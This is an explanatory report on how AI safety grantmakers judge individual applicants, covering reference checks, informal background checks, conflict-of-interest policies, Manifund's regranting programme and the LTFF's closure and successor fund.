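# Reference checks and personal vouching in AI safety grants to individuals

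## Who funds individuals in AI safety, and why they ask who knows the applicant

AI safety is technical research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the charitable money for it goes to individuals, in grants that are small by philanthropic standards, commonly tens of thousands of dollars for several months of work. Applicants often have few publications and no employer to vouch for them, so funders check references, consult researchers they trust, and give weight to recommendations from people whose judgement they already know.

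*Career development and transition funding*, Coefficient Giving's public description of one such programme, includes the example of a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a self-guided machine learning course and try some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. This applicant can show a thesis on another subject, a CV and a plan, but these documents cannot establish whether six unsupervised months will turn a physicist into a useful safety researcher.

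A reference is an opinion on an applicant from someone who knows the person or the work, usually someone the applicant has named. A thesis supervisor who tells a fund that a physicist learns fast has given a reference, and loses little if the physicist then gets nowhere. Someone who vouches for an applicant recommends that the funder pay, and stakes their own standing with the funder on the result. If a researcher vouches for several people in a row who produce nothing, the funder will stop listening to that researcher. A track record is what the applicant has already produced, including the results of earlier grants. A funder can look at it directly, but may need help judging work in an unfamiliar specialty. Grantmakers also make informal checks by asking someone the applicant did not name.

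### The funders in late 2026

Until this year, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was an obvious place to send a small funding request. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking programme that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017 for just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each.

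The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have now stepped back from it. The fund no longer takes applications or donations, according to the notice on its old page, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He also found that many of the grants he most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, created legal work and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds. The old managers will still direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding platform. About $0.9 million goes to a successor as a seed grant.

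That successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Both announcements date from 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time, and at launch he was looking for one more full-time grantmaker. The fund is always open to applications, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. Parikh wrote that it did not keep the old name because the LTFF's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and a new team had not yet earned it. He was judging the fund as funders judge applicants, by the record of the people involved.

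Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a far larger funder. Its career development and transition funding began in 2020 as money for graduate study. It later widened the description to cover independent study and people further into their careers, both of which it was already funding. In May 2026 it announced that for several weeks it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, but would make the final decisions itself. BlueDot also makes its own *Career Transition Grants*, which come with introductions to people in the field. Manifund, a funding platform, is best known in AI safety for regranting, in which a chosen individual receives a budget and decides which projects to fund.

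### Judging work before it exists

Reviewers for a journal can read the finished work and follow the proof or go through the data. The editor can pick specialists, and other readers have years to notice any mistakes the reviewers make. Academic reviewers still turn down papers that later prove important, and a grantmaker has none of these advantages. Coefficient Giving allows 250 words for the proposal and 250 more for a personal statement. From these, a CV, a transcript and a budget, its staff have to guess whether the plan is sound and whether the applicant will carry it out. Someone who doesn't know the applicant can make some progress in judging the plan, but judging the person is much harder because a weak applicant can propose the same six months of study as a strong one.

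The plan also often matters less than the applicant. Bryce Cai, one of the past recipients Coefficient Giving presents, received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety, and planned to work on introductory projects. Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, so he dropped the plan and built a test of how well AI agents can use protein-design tools. SecureBio later hired him. Funders pick such stories because they ended well, so this one doesn't show how often the grants succeed, but anyone who had scored his original proposal in detail would have been assessing work he never did.

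An LTFF manager said much the same about borderline grants in alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), the manager wrote that for many such grantees, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at research, and little came from the work the first grant paid for. If so, funders most need evidence about the person, and a former supervisor or collaborator has more of it than an application form can provide.

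Both the LTFF and its successor expected most of their grants to return little and a few to return a great deal. Such a funder learns very little from a referee who reports that the applicant is competent and pleasant, because it wants to know whether this grant could be one of the few that return a great deal.

Funders have more evidence to judge when a grantee applies again. In a public question session, Long-Term Future Fund (2020) managers wrote that they evaluated a grantee's past work in detail before renewing a grant, and that the bar for renewal tended to be higher. One manager described the first grant as partly a way to produce that evidence. Employers avoid hiring people who might turn out either very good or very bad, the manager argued, because firing is painful, and a funded period of independent work gives such people a portfolio to show. References therefore matter most for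 the first grant, when the applicant has the shortest track record.

First-time grantees got most of their scrutiny before they were paid, and little was in place to catch a mistake afterwards. Grantees had to report how they had spent the money, but the managers said in 2020 that evaluating every grant in detail would not be worthwhile because so many were small.

An acquaintance's opinion may still be wrong, because a former supervisor is forecasting too. If specialists misjudge finished papers, a supervisor predicting how a former student will do alone in a new subject will be wrong fairly often. The difficulty of judging work in advance shows only that a written application doesn't tell funders enough, and that people who know the applicant are the obvious ones to ask for more.

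### Twelve hours a grant, or four an application

The other reason is that funders have little time for each grant. In the 2023 session that Zhang hosted, one LTFF manager estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with around 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is about 2,000 hours, that comes to about 3,000 staff hours a year, or 12 hours per grant.

That figure is too high, because somebody also has to read the applications that fail. According to another answer in the same session, the fund evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended more than 300 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. If staffing over those sixteen months was also about 1.5 posts, the fund had 4,000 hours, or at most four hours per application. Those hours also had to cover fundraising, management and letters to applicants. A manager wrote that one person evaluated the vast majority of grants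 and the chair then checked the result.

For comparison, the manager who gave the figure of 250 guessed, as an outsider, that one team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. By the same arithmetic, that team had 31 to 46 hours per grant. Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger, so they presumably needed more work. Still, the LTFF had perhaps a third as much time per grant, and it was deciding on the applicants with the least on record in the field.

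In four hours, an evaluator can read a proposal, look at a code repository and write to two people who have worked with the applicant, but cannot learn a new subfield. The LTFF counted its ability to get references as one of its strengths. In the Long-Term Future Fund session of 2020, a manager said the fund preferred small individual grants partly because its managers had wide networks, through which they could "pretty quickly gather good references" on people without an established track record. References save evaluators time because a supervisor who worked with the applicant for two years can pass on a conclusion in one short call.

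Parikh, in the closing announcement from EA Funds, doubted that grantmakers mainly lacked time. He agreed that full-time staff help greatly with the routine tasks of small grants, but argued that they spend little time in contact with the work itself and, without years of prior experience, rarely understand an area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others overlook. The LTFF had for that reason relied largely on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations. If he is right, a full-time evaluator with forty hours per application would still want to call someone who knows the subject. Lundin's fund is a bet that dedicated staff are worth more than Parikh's argument allows, and there are no results to judge it by yet. EA Funds promised the first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

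### Searching, open calls and what the forms ask

Time and uncertainty also affect who gets considered at all. In *Can I apply for a grant?*, whose deadlines place it in 2023, Open Philanthropy expected to find most of its opportunities by "proactive searching and networking". It had no formal process for unsolicited proposals, expected to fund very few of them, and warned that it might not answer. Under that arrangement, who knows the applicant matters before anyone applies, because a physicist whom no one on the staff has heard of never comes up for consideration.

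The same text listed exceptions, including career development and transition funding. These open programmes let strangers send proposals to the staff without first finding someone to pass them on. But an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wrote in the 2023 session that the organisation had no open applications for technical AI safety work as such, that it found the individuals it funded there by other means, and that only one person worked full-time on grants in the area.

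By November 2026 the wording had softened. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* gives "proactive research" as the main method and no longer mentions networking. Its list of open calls includes one for founders of new AI safety organisations. Outside those calls, the funder still rarely supports unsolicited proposals. The career programme remains the natural place to apply for somebody who wants to study a curriculum alone for six months.

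EA Funds has leaned toward open applications instead. Parikh wanted to preserve a place where people could apply at any time "without needing an introduction", and Lundin expects a meaningful share of the new fund's best grants to be ones that its staff would never have known to ask for. That is a good argument for open applications, because a funder that searches only through its contacts will find only what they have noticed. But open applications also bring in more people the fund doesn't know, including some whose projects better-informed funders have already turned down (grantmakers call this adverse selection). An open fund therefore tends to make the same inquiries after a proposal arrives that a networked funder makes before inviting one.

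Applicants get little public guidance on how to prepare for those inquiries. Coefficient Giving does not list referees' names among its required materials, though the form has a few further questions, and staff may hold a short video interview or show the application to outside advisors. The Transformative AI Fund's public description does not mention referees. Neither did EA Funds' general application page, *Get funding for your high-impact project*, as it stood in January 2026, before the new fund existed.

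CEA's *Funding Approved Organizer* form is more explicit. It is for people who run local effective altruism groups, so it does not govern AI safety grants, but CEA is the charity that houses EA Funds. References are optional. CEA tells applicants that the most useful ones come from people directly involved in effective altruism and adjacent communities, especially people whose work and thinking its staff are likely to know already. If staff know a referee, they may write to that person without telling the applicant first.

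## Taking up references: whom to ask, what to ask and how much it counts

Funders usually start by checking the referees an applicant names. While the LTFF was taking applications, EA Funds told applicants on its form that it found references most useful from people in effective altruism and neighbouring communities, "especially if we are likely to be familiar with their work and thinking". CEA uses the same sentence on its form for group organisers, and its staff may contact referees they know without notice. Applicants to CEA may list someone they have not yet asked, as long as they say so and check with that person quickly once CEA wants to get in touch.

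Grantmakers have a good reason to prefer referees they know. A grantmaker who reads praise from a stranger can't tell whether that person praises everybody. If she has dealt with the referee before, she can remember who else he recommended and how they did. But this preference puts a good physicist whose supervisors have never heard of effective altruism at a disadvantage, because the same praise will count for less.

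A funder learns more by asking about things the referee saw, such as what the applicant did when a project stalled, or where she would rank among the last ten students in the group, than by asking what the referee thinks of her, which usually gets a kind answer. Some evidence supports asking referees to compare. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, a study of 3,156 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, found that ranking applications was more reliable than scoring each one. Those reviewers were judging proposals, not people they had supervised, so the result applies only loosely to references. Both methods also penalised early-career researchers.

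Fixed questions may be fairer as well. According to The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate*, reference letters about women more often contain faint praise and hedges such as "has the potential to become a strong performer", which can lead employers to rate the women lower. The bias does not appear when referees fill in a structured questionnaire.

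### Asking someone the applicant did not choose

Funders also make informal checks, and some people trust these far more. *What I've learned from informal background checks in EA* says that "curated references tell you little". Its writer, who sometimes looks into influential people in the movement before working with them, prefers to ask a trusted mutual contact who has worked with the person directly, ideally when things were going badly. Useful questions are what went wrong, how the person handled it, and whether the contact would work closely with them again. This is one person's experience, and the checks led the writer to step back only twice.

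An invented example shows how much the choice of referee could matter. Suppose 100 people apply and 20 of them deserve funding. Referees the applicants chose praise 95% of the good applicants and 80% of the rest. Independent referees the funder trusts praise 70% of the good applicants and 20% of the rest.

| | Referees the applicants chose | Trusted independent referees |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants praised | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
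| Other applicants praised | 64 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Good applicants among those praised | 19 of 83 (23%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Good applicants among those not praised | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

Praise from a referee the applicant chose barely improves on the 20% chance of picking a good applicant at random. A lack of praise is much more informative, since only one of the 17 applicants whose own referees didn't praise them is good. In this example, a funder should read named references mainly for signs of reluctance. Praise from an independent referee more than doubles the funder's chances, but a funder that relied on it alone would miss the six of the 20 good applicants who don't receive it.

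If a second referee with the same habits formed an opinion independently, the share of good applicants among those both praised would rise to about 75%. If both referees got their opinion from the same friend, the second call would add almost nothing. Shared sources are a real danger in a field where most people have heard of each other. These percentages are made up, and a named referee who answers frankly could be as useful as an independent one.

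Informal checks are seriously flawed because the applicant can't respond to them. A mutual acquaintance may be passing on one side of an old quarrel, and the applicant may never learn why they were turned down. The writer who distrusts curated references was checking on influential people, who can presumably find other partners, whereas grant applicants often have few other places to apply.

In 2023 an LTFF grantmaker described, without naming anyone, a case in which a colleague had flagged rumours about an applicant. The grantmaker investigated before deciding, then declined the application because of what they found about the applicant's integrity or character. Applicants deserve at least an investigation before a decision. Where the source allows it, the funder should also put the substance of the complaint to the applicant, because an untested rumour is very weak evidence. This can be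 difficult, because people speak frankly when they expect the funder to protect them, and in a small field an applicant can often guess who spoke.

### Outside experts and other funders

A former colleague may know an applicant well and still be unable to judge the proposed work. The LTFF grantmaker's examples from 2023 include an academic who wanted money for research in an area that none of the fund's managers knew. The grantmaker asked around and found a respected scientist in an adjacent field, who said that the supposedly new research was common. In another case, an acquaintance whom colleagues could vouch for did not know the applicant's subfield, but thought the published work lacked rigour by the standards of the wider field. Both experts could have missed something because they worked outside the applicants' specialties, but an outsider can recognise work that is already common more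 easily than work that is important.

Reviewers may be harsher when their expertise is closer to the applicant's, as they were in a blinded experiment cited by Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. So a funder shouldn't assume that a lukewarm specialist thinks less of a project than an enthusiastic generalist does. The same paper notes that social and professional networks may also affect scores. According to a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, EA Funds often asked technical advisers about a project's direction and took concerns about people's conduct to CEA's community health team. The fund managers still did most of the evaluation.

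An open fund has to worry about adverse selection, because other funders may already have turned down the same application. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. A funder makes a difference to a project only if nobody else would have paid for it, and the others may have chosen not to because they knew something the funder doesn't.

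One application to the LTFF came with a note that another funder had rejected it. When the LTFF grantmaker asked why, that funder described serious problems with the project lead's professional competence, which mattered a good deal because the field was sensitive. Another LTFF manager talked to donors who had funded projects because they were sure the LTFF would do so and thought they could move faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

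Stein-Perlman advises new grantmakers to check with the funders and experts who might know more. He warns that these people may have to keep some of their reasons secret or may not have time to explain them, so the grantmaker sometimes has to take their verdict partly on trust. He also says that many of his observations come from reasoning rather than experience. Applicants can make the check easier by telling each funder where else they have applied, as *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* advises.

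A refusal elsewhere is weak evidence until the funder learns the reason. The other funder may have had different interests or made a mistake, and if everyone copies the first refusal, one mistake shuts the applicant out everywhere. Caution can also be wrong. In another of the 2023 cases, the LTFF grantmaker had mild worries about an applicant's history and was trying to look into them when another funder paid. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true, and the grantmaker offered the case as an example of the harm too much caution can do.

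How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Replying to these examples, someone at Manifund imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the other 95 do nothing. Funding all of them leaves the world 600 units better off, and a check that screens out the one success would be a disaster. If two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000 units and careful checks become worthwhile. The commenter thought the first case was closer to reality. For six months of private study it probably is, since the most likely bad outcome is that the money is wasted. That case is less plausible for a grant that lets someone speak for the field in public or handle dangerous information.

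If an applicant has had a grant before, the funder can look at what came of it. Mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection among the cases the LTFF grantmaker listed. One applicant sounded smart and had a promising proposal, but had produced nothing with the previous grant, not even a negative result, and did not explain why. An honest report of a failed idea would have given the fund something to judge.

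### Five grants from April 2019

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and its managers published their reasons, some at length. The fund's methods changed over the years, but these explanations are unusually candid about how references affected decisions.

Alex Turner was a PhD student who wanted time to work on impact measures, which are attempts to define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that its designers can limit the change. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, admired the way Turner had taught himself the field in public. He thought the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and other researchers he had talked to agreed. But some people whose judgement he trusted were excited about it. Habryka recommended $30,000 and wrote that without their endorsement he would not have recommended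 the grant, or at least not one so large.

Habryka gave the endorsements so much weight that they overrode his own opinion of the research. He explained that he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to rely very heavily on his own view. Researchers he had consulted disagreed with one another, so he also had to decide which of them to believe.

References were just as prominent in the grant to Shahar Avin, who was to receive $40,000, mostly to hire a research assistant. Matt Wage, another manager, explained in a single sentence that the fund thought well of Avin's past work and that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". Wage may have had excellent grounds, but donors could not tell who these people were or whether they had formed their opinions independently.

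Habryka had heard generally positive reviews of Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. He had not had time to look into any of them in detail, and said this was probably the recommendation he felt least confident about. He was comfortable with less checking because the grant, at $10,000, was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. The fund had paid for an earlier event that Lummis ran, and had heard good things about it.

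A strong reference was not required, either. Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad medallists copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that tries to teach scientific thinking. Habryka did not know Yagudin, had received no major endorsement of him or his team, and called this the weakest link in the argument. He recommended the grant anyway because the team was coordinating with two groups that had done similar projects well, and because little could go wrong.

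Alex Zhu, a fund manager, recommended a $30,000 grant for independent research to Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had co-founded a software company. Srinivasan had managed six engineers there for two years. Zhu wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, would assess the quality of the work. A former co-founder knows an applicant better than most referees do, but Zhu was also one of the people deciding where the money went.

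### When the grantmaker is the referee

Zhu had disclosed the connection, and the conflict-of-interest (COI) rules that Habryka proposed the following year would not have required more. Habryka's *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* (February 2020) would have required managers to stand aside if the applicant was a close relative or a romantic partner, either currently or within the past year. Managers who shared a home with an applicant, were close friends, or had worked together on a substantial project would have had to disclose this but could still vote. They would not have had to disclose an ordinary friendship.

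Some readers thought this much too lax. They wanted managers not to vote on grants to close friends and active collaborators, and pointed out that a manager who doesn't vote can still tell the others what they know. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The managers could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant, he said, so if the one who knew the applicant stepped back, the others would end up voting only on how much they trusted that manager's word.

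When the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak tie to the applicant, Habryka would gather more references and other outside opinions, and still count the supporters' votes. Whether this works depends on who picks the referees. If the manager with the tie picks them, the fund just gets more curated references.

A later interim policy at EA Funds moved closer to the critics' position. By default, a manager with a conflict of interest took no part in the discussion or the vote, but could still comment on the application as an informal referee would. The policy allowed exceptions. If the only person who understood a research area shared a house with the applicant, and no other suitable grantmaker was available, the fund might still make the grant after bringing in more people to discuss the conflict.

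Coefficient Giving has more staff to share the work. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant ties, including close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend disclosing the tie to the people who approve the grant, finding an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Its recommendation depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, which was also Habryka's difficulty.

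### How well references predict performance

Employers have relied on references for much longer than AI safety funders have, and psychologists have studied how well they work. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They gave each method a validity, which is the correlation between candidates' results on it and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Reference checks had a validity of 0.26, so they accounted for roughly 7% of the differences in performance (0.26 squared is about 0.07). Structured interviews, in which candidates get the same planned questions, scored 0.51, and tests on samples of the work scored 0.54.

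These figures were probably too high. Researchers can only measure the performance of people who got the job, and if the weakest candidates are missing, a selection method may look less useful than it is. Analysts therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier analysts had adjusted far too much. They had often applied a correction suited to studies of applicants to studies of existing staff, which needed little correction because employers had usually hired those staff by some other method. With better corrections and some newer studies, the correlation fell to 0.42 for structured interviews, to 0.33 for work samples and from 0.38 to 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Some specialists dispute the revision because it amounts to making no correction for most methods.

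Sackett and colleagues had too little information to recalculate the figure for reference checks. People therefore still quote 0.26, but it comes from a set of estimates that mostly shrank when re-examined. Schmidt and Hunter also listed a much higher figure, 0.49, for ratings by peers, but it doesn't show that an applicant's collaborators can predict how well the applicant will do the job. Sackett and colleagues traced it to studies that commonly compared peers' ratings with supervisors' ratings of traits such as industriousness, rather than with job performance.

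None of this applies directly to research grants. The employment studies mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and an independent researcher has no supervisor. A correlation also describes how well a method sorts people across the whole range, whereas a fund that hopes for a few exceptional results cares mainly about the top. A referee who is poor at telling average candidates from good ones might still notice an extraordinary one, or might not. A reader also can't tell from a single figure for "reference checks" whether a frank call to a trusted colleague predicts performance better than a letter from a referee the candidate picked.

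The employment research does give funders a reason to doubt that references should decide a grant alone, as they nearly did for Turner. Managers at another EA fund, which deals largely with charities, said that a glowing reference could tip them towards an application they were undecided about, and that mixed reviews made them more likely to reject one they already doubted. With a validity of 0.26, references should count for about that much at most. The methods that did best in the revised estimates were all specific to the job, and a funder can copy them fairly easily by asking every applicant the same prepared questions about the proposed research, or by setting a small piece of it as a trial.

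## Letting people who know the field decide: regranting and public endorsement

A fund that trusts a researcher's judgment can ask for their opinion on each applicant, or it can give them a budget and let them choose which projects to fund. Manifund takes the second approach and calls the people who receive these budgets regrantors. Most of them have other jobs in AI safety, and each can fund a project without persuading a committee. The model came from the Future Fund, a short-lived charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By Manifund's account, the Future Fund gave out about $100 million over six months.

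### How a regrant is made

Donors can give to the programme as a whole or to particular regrantors. In the first round, in 2023, Manifund had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million and nominated the people with the largest budgets, while Manifund's staff picked those with the smallest.

A grant usually starts with a regrantor talking to somebody they might fund, though anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's site and hope a regrantor notices it. The regrantor chooses an amount and writes an explanation. Manifund then checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its charitable mission, and sends the money. Under its rules, Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but defers strongly to the regrantor. It publishes both parties' names, the project description, the amount and the explanation, and advises people who need privacy to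 apply elsewhere.

Regrantors still ask for references. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* includes a grant comment from Thomas Larsen, who had asked several people he trusted about a research team and heard only praise. Joel Becker said colleagues had heavily influenced his view of another group.

Manifund lets regrantors fund their own projects, but it scrutinises those grants more closely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put $250,000 of his budget into a publishing platform that the Center was setting up. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who admire the Center can give to it directly, he argued, whereas the programme exists for donors who want Hendrycks to find work they have never heard of. Hendrycks objected to being made an example when the platform had been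 running for only two weeks.

Manifund's choice of regrantors has also drawn complaints. In 2023 an anonymous commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who built the website, had $50,000 to give away even though she had no grantmaking experience and was the partner of Austin Chen, Manifund's founder. Chen replied that he and Weinberg, by then his wife, had taken budgets mainly to learn what it was like to use their own site, and had told their main donor beforehand. Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad but said it had made the site much better. Another reader thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing.

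EA Funds' interim policy kept a manager with a conflict of interest out of the decision by default. Manifund mostly relies on publishing the grant with an explanation and letting others object. This protects donors only if somebody reads the explanation and knows enough to spot an undeclared tie.

### Thirteen people who can each say yes

The simplest argument for regranting is speed. Manifund can pay a grantee less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant, which helps someone who needs computing time or a plane ticket. Regrantors can also approach people who haven't asked for money, and may know things about them that an application wouldn't include. Manifund advises regrantors to "fund people, not projects", and compares the job to hiring.

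Manifund also wants many people looking for projects in different places. A full-time grantmaker's best ideas run out eventually, and Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. The programme's dashboard lists 146 grants for the funding year that began that April, averaging just under $14,000. They include $32,000 for one person's three-month move into AI safety research and $900 for a student to present work at a conference. But more than half the money went to eight projects run by organisations or teams, with the most, $365,000, going to Forethought, a research group.

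The programme is small even compared with other funders of individuals. BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding in September 2026. By November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Letting each regrantor act alone makes it more likely that an odd but excellent project finds a backer, but also that a bad one does. If all 13 look at a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly funding it, the chance that at least one does is about 75%. A committee that needed a majority would almost never make that mistake, but it would also almost never fund a good project whose merit only one member in ten could recognise.

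Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of projects, as in Chen's two hypothetical portfolios described earlier. Funding everything gained 600 units in the first, which had one big success and four failures a tenth its size, but lost 1,000 in the second, which had two big successes and three equally big failures.

Suppose a screen stops half the harmful projects but also mistakenly stops a quarter of the good ones. On average, the first portfolio falls from 600 to 550, because the screen sometimes rejects the one project that mattered. The second portfolio improves from a loss of 1,000 to zero. A regrantor who screens lightly therefore has to be able to tell when a project could do serious damage.

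### What the Timaeus grant repaid

Manifund's favourite evidence for regranting is a grant it helped make in August 2023. Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted six months of funding to test developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. According to their proposal on Manifund, they had no other funding yet, though they had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large funder backed by the investor Jaan Tallinn.

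Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme. Hubinger became the main funder, and he and three other regrantors (Weinberg, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch) together provided $143,200. Richardson considers this the ideal case for regranting because donors could see from public information that Hubinger did good work, but Hubinger had private information about Hoogland.

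The team founded Timaeus and received $455,000 from SFF that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the first grant to Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so its funding grew about 53-fold. Multiplying the first grant of $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had put into regranting by then.

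The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Manifund calls it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the right figure were below about 14%, the grant would no longer cover the cost of the programme. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' shares as later ones buy in. Manifund assumes that donors buy the same share of the project each year. If that share were 15%, three more years of fundraising would leave the 2023 donors with 61% of their original stake, worth $4.7 million. AI safety also had far more money in 2026 than in 2023, which must account for some of the 53-fold growth.

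A bigger problem is that the calculation measures funding rather than effects on AI safety. The $160 million reflects how much Coefficient Giving expects from Resolution. Those expectations may be right, but Resolution has yet to turn the money into safer AI. Richardson also looked at the research and thought it had validated a central idea behind developmental interpretability, though he said he was not well placed to judge the agenda's chances of success.

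Manifund picked this grant out of hundreds after seeing how it ended. That is less misleading because the comparison is with the cost of the whole programme, which includes the money spent on grants that achieved nothing. The comparison doesn't count any harm that grants did. If one grant in several hundred accounts for the return, donors learn little about whether next year's regrantors will find another like it.

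Hoogland is "pretty sure" that visible backers played a significant role in winning the SFF grant and others. If so, the regrantors helped bring in the later funding that Manifund now counts as evidence of their judgement. They could still have been right about Timaeus, but a less promising project with the same famous backers might have raised money too.

The four regrantors who funded Timaeus may not have judged it independently. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that Weinberg and Kidd added money based on Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Richardson treats support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project deserves funding, but a donor who counted these four as separate judgments would have counted Hubinger's more than once.

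The grant's most plausible effect was to let Timaeus start sooner. Hoogland says the team began months earlier because of it, and Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway. Several extra months of good research for $143,000 may well be a bargain, but that is a much smaller claim than saying the grant repaid the cost of the whole programme.

### What Becker's network turned up

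Joel Becker was one of the first regrantors, with $50,000 to spend. He expected his advantage to be an unusually large professional network. He had no deep expertise in any one area, but he had run a selective fellowship and thought he was good at choosing people. When he reviewed his eight grants, worth about $51,000, he concluded that he had been mostly wrong about the advantage of his network. Only one grant, to an organisation run by Greg Sadler, came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one other, to the AI consciousness researcher Robert Long, came from private knowledge he would have had anyway.

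Becker had a few guesses about why. He had met fewer people in person that year, and he thought conversation produced more leads than just having talented contacts. His budget was too small for the most ambitious suggestions, such as founding a new organisation. The people he asked also weren't in the habit of looking for new opportunities, and the person who recommended Sadler had already made a regrant to him.

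Becker was still happy with his grants. He had been the first donor to nearly all the recipients, and at least three, including Long, would not have asked for money without him. His $7,200 paid for five weeks of Long's research, and Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. The largest share of Becker's money went to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that he thought other philanthropists were avoiding for political reasons. By the time he wrote his review, his grantees had found significant funding elsewhere, with the notable exception of ChinaTalk. It now has five full-time staff and has received money from Coefficient Giving.

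Becker's experience is better evidence for giving independent people money to grant than for the idea that they already know whom to fund. He did best by noticing people whom other funders had missed or found awkward, and by persuading some of them to ask for funding. He also left several promising projects to grantmakers with more expertise, who funded all of them. His main worry was that a regrantor's first few grants look unusually strong because they use up the best leads, so doubling the budget might not double the results.

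### Choosing the regrantors

Manifund's most important decision is who gets a budget. It wants people who have a record of being right early and can spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. It prefers people without easy access to other money, since a professional grantmaker might have funded the same projects anyway. In his review, Richardson listed three grants he thought were a poor fit for the programme. Chen noticed that they tended to be large, to go to established organisations, and to come from one extremely busy regrantor.

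Manifund has published a 2026 wish list of people it would like to give $50,000 each if it raises $2 million, though not all of them have agreed. Manifund looks for taste, energy and "dealflow", meaning a steady supply of people and projects to consider. The list includes past regrantors, employees of AI companies, investors, and founders whom Manifund funded early, such as Hoogland and Long. Founders who have built something good may well recognise others who can, and may know many of them.

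This also means that one generation's grantees help to choose the next. Manifund admits that the list "could use more" people from other fields, countries and age groups, but under that heading it names only a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre. The next section discusses whether this makes the field insular. The problem for Manifund is that 15 regrantors who know the same people would find many of the same projects.

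### Public endorsements at grantmaking.ai

A new donor may not know which regrantor to trust either. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, says that experienced grantmakers' opinions of projects stay in private conversations that new donors never hear. It proposes that people publish their endorsements and criticisms instead, and build a track record as judges of grants.

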